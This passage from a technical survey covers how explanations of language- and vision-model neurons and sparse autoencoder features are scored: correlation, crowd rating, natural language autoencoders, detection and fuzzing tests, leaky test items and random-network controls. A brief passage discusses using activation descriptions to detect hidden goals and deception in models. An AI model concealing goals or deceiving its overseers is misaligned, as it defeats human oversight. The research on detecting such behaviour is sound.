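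Accuracy barely changes because almost all of the inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the label, and these count as agreement regardless of the other inputs. Accuracy works well for a neuron that fires on a tenth of its inputs, but it is of little use for the many neurons that fire far more rarely, or for SAE features, which are trained to fire rarely.

Only the five scores marked "yes" passed. Eleven failed and two gave mixed results. On the real units, correlation fell in more than 99% of cases in both tests, but recall never fell when the researchers added labels. Mistakes in real labels are not random, so the researchers repeated the tests on an image model using broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and the same scores passed.

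Correlation passes only if the inputs are a fair sample, and OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random texts was not one. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones, the score fell for only 60% of the real units in the Extra Labels test. A few random inputs rarely include one on which the label is wrong, as with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". In the simulation of a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand, the extra labels lowered the score in only 2.7% of trials.

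Generating inputs from the explanation creates the opposite bias. A researcher who generates pictures of dogs and compares them with an ordinary collection will usually count the whole collection as "not dog", although it contains some dogs, so the concept vector is missing labels. Such studies tend to use scores that ignore missing labels, such as the mean activation difference, and so favour narrow explanations. The audit of GPT-2 XL avoided this by calculating precision on generated sentences and recall on existing text.

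Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, so the researchers also compared the scores on units whose concept is known, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets almost 0. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. Final neurons may differ from hidden ones, so this ranking is less certain than the test results.

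Another defect of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to every activation. In one model, adding 1 reduced its result from about 0.9 to less than 0.05, because neurons with a high average activation then seemed to match concepts that are nearly always present. The next layer can cancel out such a constant, so the constant is irrelevant to what the neuron does. Correlation subtracts the average, so adding a constant does not change it.

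### Paying people to judge

Correlation is expensive to measure with human raters, because in principle they have to judge every input, not just the top ones. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to test 1,000 explanations, and they put the cost at around $600 for one explanation of one neuron, with three raters for each image.

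The researchers first reduced the number of images they needed by using importance sampling. Correlation is an average over images, and most images contribute almost nothing to it. The researchers drew images with a probability roughly proportional to their expected contribution, then corrected for this in the average, so that an image ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. OpenAI's mixture of top and random texts had no such correction. An image's contribution depends on whether it fits the label, which the raters have yet to judge, so the researchers used a rough estimate from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They needed about 30 times fewer images than with uniform sampling for the same error.

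The other saving came from combining the ratings with Bayes' rule. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If 1% of images fit a label and raters make independent mistakes, an image has only a 6% chance of fitting after one rater says "yes", and a 31% chance after two out of two do. A majority vote would count both images as certain to fit. Applying Bayes' rule, with SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting probability, reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The study cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 for the same accuracy without the two techniques.

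The 1,000 explanations came from five methods, each applied to 100 neurons in each of two image models. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.195. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it could use only one concept. CLIP-Dissect was second at 0.160. The other three methods, including two that use large language models to write detailed descriptions, scored between 0.120 and 0.125. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Linear Explanations did best because it is the only method that fits the full range of activations, and that the language models' labels are too specific because they describe the images that activate a neuron most.

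The ranking warrants some caution because two of the study's researchers developed the winning method, Linear Explanations, and because SigLIP, which that method uses to choose its labels, also influenced the ratings. When the researchers left SigLIP out of the pooling, Linear Explanations still came first in both image models, but its lead over the runner-up was only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the individual averages. Even the best method's labels predicted the neurons poorly.

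### Error bounds and sets of candidates

A score from a limited collection of images may differ from the score on all the images the model could meet. The risk grows when a method tries thousands of labels and keeps the best, because one of them may fit by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on this error. If a method chooses among *m* labels using *n* randomly sampled images, then with probability 1 − δ the measured accuracy of every label is within

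√( ln(2*m*/δ) / (2*n*) )

of its true value. The chosen label is then at most twice this far below the best label on the list. For 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023.

The margin is much wider for other scores when concepts are rare. If a label fits one image in a thousand, precision is calculated from only ten of the 10,000 images, and the margin becomes 0.73, which is too wide to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1. (Yan and colleagues call this quantity recall, because they treat the neuron as the predictor.) The same happens with AUROC, the probability that a random image that fits the label activates the neuron more than a random image that does not. For IoU, the margin is about 0.10 if the neuron counts as firing on 5% of the images. Accuracy has the narrowest margin, but it is one of the scores that failed both label tests, so even a precise estimate of it cannot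 separate a good label from a bad one.

Yan and colleagues also propose giving a neuron a set of possible labels. They resample the original images with replacement 100 times and run the labelling method on each sample. They add labels to the set, most frequent first, until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect's varied more and included odd ones such as "bibliographic".

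They can put a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label, assuming that this label is among the candidates and that its true score beats every other candidate's by some margin. A polysemantic neuron may have no such label. Resampling also cannot reveal a kind of image that the original collection lacks. Oikarinen and colleagues cite earlier work on the language model BERT, in which neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another.

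### Rebuilding a layer from its description

All of these scores concern one unit at a time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has developed a way to score a description of everything a layer holds at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers that the original model keeps for a token at a chosen layer, and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. If *h* is the original list, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average list, the score is

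fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A reconstructor that always returns the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the copies together to reduce the reconstruction error, which raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the descriptions were probably not written in a code that only the two copies could use.

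The descriptions contain real information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B had to name attributes such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text itself.

But a high score does not make every statement in a description true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer made many false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. For example, it named a chronicle that a passage about Korean historical records did not mention. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual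 claims.

Claims about what the model is doing are harder still to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description that says an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to find the right numbers. If so, deleting the part about bad news would not change the score, and replacing it with a false purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. OpenAI's ablation score had a similar weakness. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* adds that even a description that seems absurd, such as one about dogs when the text is a recipe, cannot strictly be called false, because nobody knows for certain what the activation represents.

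Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and test them in other ways. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new line ended with a rhyme that fit the edit about half the time. In another case, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the prompt, even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often.

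Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the activation to the model's behaviour. They doubt that the experiments show what kind of state it is, since a belief about rewards and a simple record of the instructions could respond to the edit in the same way. They add that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, where people most want to use the method. They propose listing claims about purpose separately and editing them one at a time. If an edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score does not support the claim. If the reconstruction changes, a researcher can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

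## Labels for sparse autoencoder features and the scores they earn

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have one language model write the labels and another judge them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built open-source tools for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They considered simulation scoring, which OpenAI had used for neurons, too expensive. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features by simulation with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would cost at least $3,600, compared with $600 to $700 for the yes-or-no tests they proposed instead. They argue that little is lost by using these simpler tests, because an SAE feature is zero on almost every token and the main difficulty is predicting whether it fires at all.

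### How a language model labels and scores a feature

Paulo and colleagues ran two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each SAE feature fired. For each feature, they prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with markers around the tokens on which the feature fired and a list of the activation strengths. The 70B model then generated a short description of the feature.

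The choice of excerpts affects the label. For one feature, Llama's label based on the excerpts with the highest activations described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When the excerpts came from the whole range of activation strengths, the label also included "buff" and "Buffy", and its detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top excerpts produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while excerpts from the whole range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, labels based on the whole range scored slightly higher.

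In detection scoring, a language model judge receives the label and five excerpts at a time and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 excerpts that activate the feature, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 that do not.

In fuzzing scoring, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether all the marked tokens fit the label. In an example from the judge's instructions, the label is about positions in American football. An excerpt with "tight end" marked is correct, and one with "about" and "men" marked is wrong.

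Each score is the share of answers the judge gets right, so guessing gives 0.5. A label can do well on only one of the two tests. One label described verbs that connect a subject with further details about it, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could match a marked "is" to the label, but such verbs occur in so many sentences that the label didn't help it find the right excerpts.

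| Labels for | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Features of an SAE with 131,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Features of an SAE with 16,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons of Gemma 2 9B, counting only the 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Features of an untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection therefore track human ratings about as closely as simulation does, and they take less compute.

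### Intervention scoring

Detection and fuzzing concern only the inputs that activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma write words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its detection score was 0.6. Intervention scoring tests labels that describe such effects:

1. Collect 40 prompts, each ending at the first token on which the feature fires.
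2. Strengthen the feature at the end of 10 of these prompts and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. A language model turns the lists into a label, such as "numbers".
3. On the other 30 prompts, let the model write up to eight tokens twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened.
4. Show each passage to a judge, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and record the probability the judge gives to the label as the next words.

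The score is the average gain in log probability:

intervention score = average of log *p*(label | text with the feature strengthened) − average of log *p*(label | ordinary text)

If strengthening the feature raises the label's probability from 1% to 4% on every prompt, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. Strengthening a feature enough can make a model produce the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and that output is easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions that shift the next-token probabilities by the same amount.

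Features of trained SAEs scored higher than features of a random SAE and the same features with shuffled labels. The intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. A feature with a low fuzzing score may therefore still have a sensible label, but one that describes the feature's effects.

### Test items that give away the answer

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores SAE features with their labels and scores. Its fuzzing tests have a flaw, which *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) traced to how the scoring program marks tokens. In excerpts where the feature fires, the program marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. In the other excerpts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, which is the average number of tokens with any activation in the firing excerpts, rounded up. Weak activations count towards this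 number but aren't marked, so the excerpts where the feature doesn't fire end up with more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. In one test, every excerpt that activated the feature had one mark and every other excerpt had two.

One can therefore do well by counting marks, without reading the label or even the words. Chen's count rule answers "yes" unless an excerpt has exactly *n* marks. Chen compared it with the stored answers of language-model judges on 1,001 tests, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of firing excerpts accepted and the share of silent excerpts rejected.

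The count rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it *n*. A second rule, which doesn't use *n*, outputs "yes" if an excerpt has fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt in the same test. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, so he preregistered a second trial to test it, unchanged, on 500 other features.

| Judge or rule | First 500 features | 500 held-out features |
|---|---|---|
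| Count rule, told *n* | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Fewer marks than the test's maximum | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Language-model judges | 0.838 | 0.844 |

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by rerunning a published version of the scoring program. The program also reproduced the stored order of the excerpts in all 2,030 tests he checked. On the 27 tests available for a Gemma model, the rule without the hint scored 0.837 and the judges scored 0.794, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

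OpenAI's neuron data has a similar weakness. The published files list each neuron's five high-activation texts before the random ones. On 400 neurons, predicting 1 for every token of the first five texts and 0 for everything else gave an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 never saw this ordering, so it could not have used it. But the comparison shows that knowing which texts activate a neuron strongly is enough to beat GPT-4's score, even without knowing which words in them do so. A label that names the topic of those texts does deserve some credit for identifying them. Chen recommends reporting separately how well the predictions match the activations within each text.

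He also proposes a rule for reporting any score of this kind. Let *S* be the best score that any rule achieves on the same test items without using the label or the text. A judge's score then counts as evidence for the label only if

score with the real label > *S*, and score with another feature's label ≤ *S*

The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition on average, but this doesn't show that the judges exploited the flaw. Chen tested this by giving each silent excerpt the same marks as a firing excerpt of equal length and running the judge again. The count rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Paulo and colleagues' result for random labels also suggests that judges weren't counting marks, because a judge that did could have scored well with any label. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on whether the middle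 token was marked, since the strongest activation sits there in most firing excerpts. It accepted firing excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, though those excerpts may simply have been harder.

A score of 0.84 on these tests is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a label is correct. But Chen does not show that published rankings of SAEs or features are wrong. In the table of Paulo and colleagues' results, the fuzzing scores for the two sizes of Gemma 2 9B SAE differ by 0.03. When Chen removed the clue from the marks, the gap between those SAEs changed by only 0.004, although his judge had not reproduced the larger SAE's advantage even before he removed it. In a further test, Chen found no sign that the position of the strongest activation changes which features rank highest, but he could not establish that the test would have detected such an effect.

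Chen made better test items by cutting new excerpts at random positions, so that the middle position was not a clue to the activations. A commercial model called Jev then predicted the activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right label, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. Always guessing the middle token scored 0.003.

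### Random networks and random directions

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some places matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar control for neural networks. A researcher applies the whole method to a network with random weights, which cannot have learned the mechanism, and checks whether the method still produces an explanation. The paper demonstrates this with a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better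 than chance. The usual correction for multiple comparisons should remove those correlations, but it does not help when a result clearly beats chance and is still no better than one from a random network. The paper regards these as the harder cases.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations of these random networks, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and computed fuzzing scores. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest.

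In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but replaced its input for each token with new random numbers every time the token occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The fuzzing scores then fell close to chance, so the judge was not simply accepting everything.

A random network preserves a lot of the structure of its input. Suppose the activations going into a layer are *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of many concepts, nearly all zero, and *D* holds one direction per concept. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, and an SAE can still look for them. (Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found in small examples that these can preserve the structure too, or even make it sparser, but they do not claim to have settled which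 effect explains their result.)

The features of the trained and random networks do differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise like this, so their features mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens, which makes labels for them easy to write and check.

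A label for a feature of a random network may also be correct. If the feature fires only on the word "because", then "the word *because*" correctly describes its inputs. But a high average score doesn't show that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues say their result does not show that SAEs miss meaningful features in trained networks, only that average scores are not enough to demonstrate that SAEs find them.

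Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. In one version, the directions that the SAE adds up to rebuild the activations had to stay close to their random starting values throughout training (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). GPT-4o mini wrote labels for 200 features from each SAE, and a second copy scored them by detection. The average score was 0.88 for the SAE with nearly fixed directions and 0.90 for a normal SAE.

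This match is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still gain a component of 0.6 from training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with more than 2,000 axes, that is enough to move the direction substantially towards a real concept. Training could also change the other half of the SAE, which determines when each feature fires, and detection tests only when a feature fires. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed that half at random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

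| Random part | Trained parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole SAE (Paulo and colleagues) | Language model | Detection 0.54, near chance |
| The half of the SAE that decides when features fire (Korznikov and colleagues) | Language model, rest of the SAE | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Starting directions, with limited movement (Korznikov and colleagues) | Language model, rest of the SAE | Detection 0.88, against 0.90 normally |
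| The language model (Heap and colleagues) | SAE | Fuzzing similar to a trained model in the largest Pythia |

The results are consistent with each other if a feature becomes easy to label mainly because the SAE has fitted the feature's firing to patterns in the activations. Those patterns can come from the text as well as from what the model has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues found similar results with other measures. In an SAE with completely fixed random directions, the best feature for a concept such as sentiment or programming language predicted it with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a normal SAE. They suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. An SAE with fixed random directions reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE and 79% for one with nearly fixed directions.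 They describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and suggest that a new design should have to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

### One label for a hundred features

A label can describe a feature correctly and still not distinguish it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, in 18 places across the two models. But the experts noted that one of these features fires in algebra, another in scientific text and another in several languages.

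McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one feature among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, which is 9.50 for 722 features. If *n*ₐ features share label *a*, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ *n*ₐ bits to find the right one, or about 6.7 bits for "plural nouns". The information in the labels is therefore

log₂ *N* − Σₐ (*n*ₐ / *N*) log₂ *n*ₐ = 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits

The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

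These numbers come from an unusual sample. Nearly all the most common labels concern singular and plural words or gender, so the experts had evidently concentrated on a few topics in grammar, where features are bound to resemble each other. Randomly chosen features might overlap less. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap at least as often, but did not test this. Such labels tend to be longer, so two with the same meaning will rarely match word for word, and counting identical labels would miss much of the overlap.

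Shared labels are harmless for some purposes. If two models each have a feature for plural nouns, both features should get that label. But a shared label is ambiguous when a researcher uses it as a name, for example by reporting that a model uses "the plural noun feature" to choose a verb when dozens of features fit that description.

Detection scoring cannot reveal the problem because it tests each feature separately. If two features fire on the same texts and have the same label, they get the same score. Paulo and colleagues noticed a related weakness in the excerpts on which a feature does not fire. Randomly chosen excerpts of this kind seldom contain the feature's usual words in a different context, so the test cannot show whether the feature fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggested using excerpts on which similar features fire as the counterexamples.

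McCann's discrimination score does this. For a feature *f*, take the *k* features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each such neighbour *g*, draw pairs of texts: *t*⁺, on which *f* fires and *g* does not, and *t*⁻, on which *g* fires and *f* does not. The judge *J* sees only the label of *f* and gives each text a probability that the feature fires. Then

discrimination score = average over neighbours and pairs of [1 if *J*(*t*⁺) > *J*(*t*⁻), otherwise 0]

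Suppose *f* fires on plural nouns in algebra and *g* fires on plural nouns in legal text. If the label for *f* is "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer either text and will be right about half the time. If the label is "plural nouns in algebra", the judge should nearly always be right. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, scoring a label takes 32 comparisons. McCann has not yet tried this test on real labels.

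He also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then drop to less than 0.01. This correction seems too crude, because adding any extra word to a label would restore its score, even if the word was uninformative.

Test texts written from the label, like those in the audit of GPT-2 XL, can also expose a broad label. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such texts to test labels for features of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia described one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text about web pages written from that label did not activate the feature at all. A text written from a label that named the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21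 and 28 out of 100 in the two layers tested, while labels from a model that He and colleagues had trained to write them scored 46 and 55. That training rewarded text that activates the feature, which is very close to what this test measures. But labels by GPT-5, which had no such training, also scored much higher than the default ones, at 39 and 49.

### Features that fire on a concept but do not affect it

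All of these tests except intervention scoring ask only when a feature fires. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a feature that is strongly associated with a concept also matters for the model's handling of it. Its authors trained SAEs on two layers each of two Pythia models and used the next token as the concept. They assigned each feature the token with the highest enrichment:

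enrichment = (frequency of the token after positions where the feature fires) / (frequency of the token overall)

If "York" makes up one token in 1,000 overall but one in ten after the feature fires, its enrichment is 100. The threshold for accepting a feature was an enrichment of 4. The researchers first tested this threshold on 16 meaningless features they had built, including random directions, scrambled versions of real features and features that hardly ever fire, and none passed.

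They then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and, on fresh text, subtracted each feature's contribution from the model's activations. If the feature matters specifically for token *C*, this should damage predictions of *C* more than other predictions. With Δ*L* for the increase in prediction error, the test statistic was

*S* = (Δ*L* on *C* − Δ*L* elsewhere) / (standard error of the difference)

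A feature counted as supported if *S* was above 1.96 and the prediction of *C* itself got worse. The researchers could compare 405 of the features with control features that had a similar level of activity and were tested on the same tokens.

| Model and layer | Pairs | Enriched features supported | Controls supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% |
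| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% |

Enrichment is informative, since the enriched features passed about 90 times as often as the controls. But for more than half of the most strongly enriched features, the test found no specific effect on the token that would have supplied their label. Some of these may be false negatives, caused by redundant features or, for rare tokens, by a standard error too large for a small effect to be detectable. The later layer did better in both models, perhaps because it is closer to the output and the concept here is the next token.

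Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observed activations do not in general determine how a model will react to an intervention. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and *h*₂ is 0 on every collected text. One model's output is *h*₁ and another's is *h*₁ + 5*h*₂. The two models behave identically on these texts, so every correlation, probe or ranking computed from the texts is the same for both. But raising *h*₂ by 1 leaves the first model's output unchanged and increases the second's by 5.

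In real SAEs, the problem arises when strengthening or removing a feature moves the activations in a direction that did not vary across the observed texts. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of a typical change lay outside the observed variation, partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 in a group. Larger collections of prompts would cover more directions.

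Somebody who has the model's weights can get the missing information by computing the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. For an intervention that adds Δ to the activations *h*, the predicted effect on an output *F* is

predicted effect = average over prompts of Δ · ∇*F*(*h*)

Predicting a feature's effect on the output from the gradient takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with those of linear probes, for features of models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When they set single features to zero and the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probes use only the last token of the prompt, so they predict no change when a feature fires only on earlier tokens. This probably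 accounts for some of their misses.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". One method selected 39 features for this task, ranking them by how their activations vary with the answer. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so the 23rd had been suppressing the answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, as an illustration.

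The gradient describes the effect of a small change. The gradient itself changes over a larger one, so the prediction may become less accurate the harder a researcher pushes a feature. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's SAE experiments using Llama 3.1. They steered the model with features, but the results depended heavily on the strength of the push, the layer and the context.

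## Benchmarks built so that the right explanation is known

Nobody knows the right explanation of a neuron in GPT-2 XL or a feature in Gemma 2, so when a label scores badly, the problem may be the label, the unit or the test. To find out which, researchers build something whose explanation they already know and check whether a method finds it. They have done this with ordinary functions, artificial neurons, whole networks and artificial activations.

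### Functions in place of neurons

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions that stand in for parts of a network. A thousand take numbers, and another thousand edit strings, for example by reversing a word. Some of the numeric functions have added noise, and some return random values within an interval. The remaining functions imitate parts of a language model. Of these, 140 respond to one subject, such as plants, and 60 respond to either of two subjects. Others return facts, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception, such as for countries in Asia.

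A language model called Vicuna simulates the neuron. It is prompted to answer 1 if a word is associated with the subject and 0 if not. The neuron's output is *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁), where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the two answers. The output averaged 0.85 for words that people had chosen for a subject and 0.08 for words chosen for other subjects, so the ground truth is slightly noisy.

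The method under test is usually an agent, a language model that can run the function on any input but can't see its code. In one example, GPT-4 first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" got a high output. It then tried other vehicles: "bus" and "motorcycle" scored above 0.95, "bicycle" 0.41 and "train" 0.13, while "airplane", "boat" and "helicopter" scored close to zero. GPT-4 concluded that the function was selective for "ground transportation vehicles". The true subject was road transport, so the description is slightly too broad because it includes trains, even though GPT-4 had already seen the low output for "train".

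Schwettmann and colleagues used a version of Vicuna trained to judge descriptions written in words. The judge reads a description and three examples, one from the real function and two from other functions, and picks the example that fits the description. It does this ten times per function, and random guessing would be right a third of the time. If the function has an exception, two of the ten real examples come from the exception, so the judge can still pick correctly eight times using a description that leaves it out.

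For numeric functions, the agent also has to write code. If *f* is the real function and *g* is the agent's version, the code passes if

(average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²) / (average of *f*(*x*)²) < 0.1

for *x* between −128 and 128. This test can also be lenient. One function stays at 9.7, drops steeply around *x* = 6 and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50, so the drop was in its data, but it placed the drop between −6 and 0. Its code is right over most of the range and has an error of only about 0.04 by this formula, which is low enough to pass.

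The success rates for GPT-4 were as follows.

| Functions | Form of the answer | GPT-4 chooses the inputs | Fixed examples only | Fixed examples, then its own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 33% | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 23% | – | – |
| Strings | Words | 82% | – | – |
| One or two subjects | Words | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts | Words | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed small regions where a function behaved differently. It also tended to start by testing common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders or *The New York Times*. Giving the agent ten examples to start with, two of which fitted the subject, solved much of this problem but also gave away part of the answer. The models tested date from 2023, and current agents would probably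 do better.

Most of the functions in FIND have no internal parts that a method could examine or remove. Small trained networks approximate some of the numeric functions, but Schwettmann and colleagues let the agents see only their outputs. Used this way, the benchmark can show whether a method correctly describes how a unit's outputs depend on its inputs, but not whether it can find the unit in a network or work out what later layers do with those outputs. Every function also has a short correct description, which a real neuron may lack.

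### Units that respond to two concepts

Some of the same researchers later built 85 artificial vision neurons to test MAIA, an agent based on the vision-language model GPT-4V that can generate and edit images for its experiments. An object detector supplies each neuron's activation. Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two concepts, such as trains or musical instruments. The rest respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

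Human judges saw the true label and chose the closer of two descriptions. Across the three types of neuron, they preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's 53% of the time and to MILAN's 73% of the time. MILAN is an older method that describes only the images that activate a neuron most. A forced choice can't show that the preferred description is correct, since a description that names one of two concepts will beat one that names neither. In some runs, MAIA generated one image with an unusually high activation and narrowed its description to fit that image.

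A neuron that responds equally to two concepts and nothing else is an easy case of polysemanticity. The real neurons in earlier sections often respond to many fragments, with different strengths. The test is also limited to things the detector can recognise, which excludes edges and abstract patterns such as spokes around a hub.

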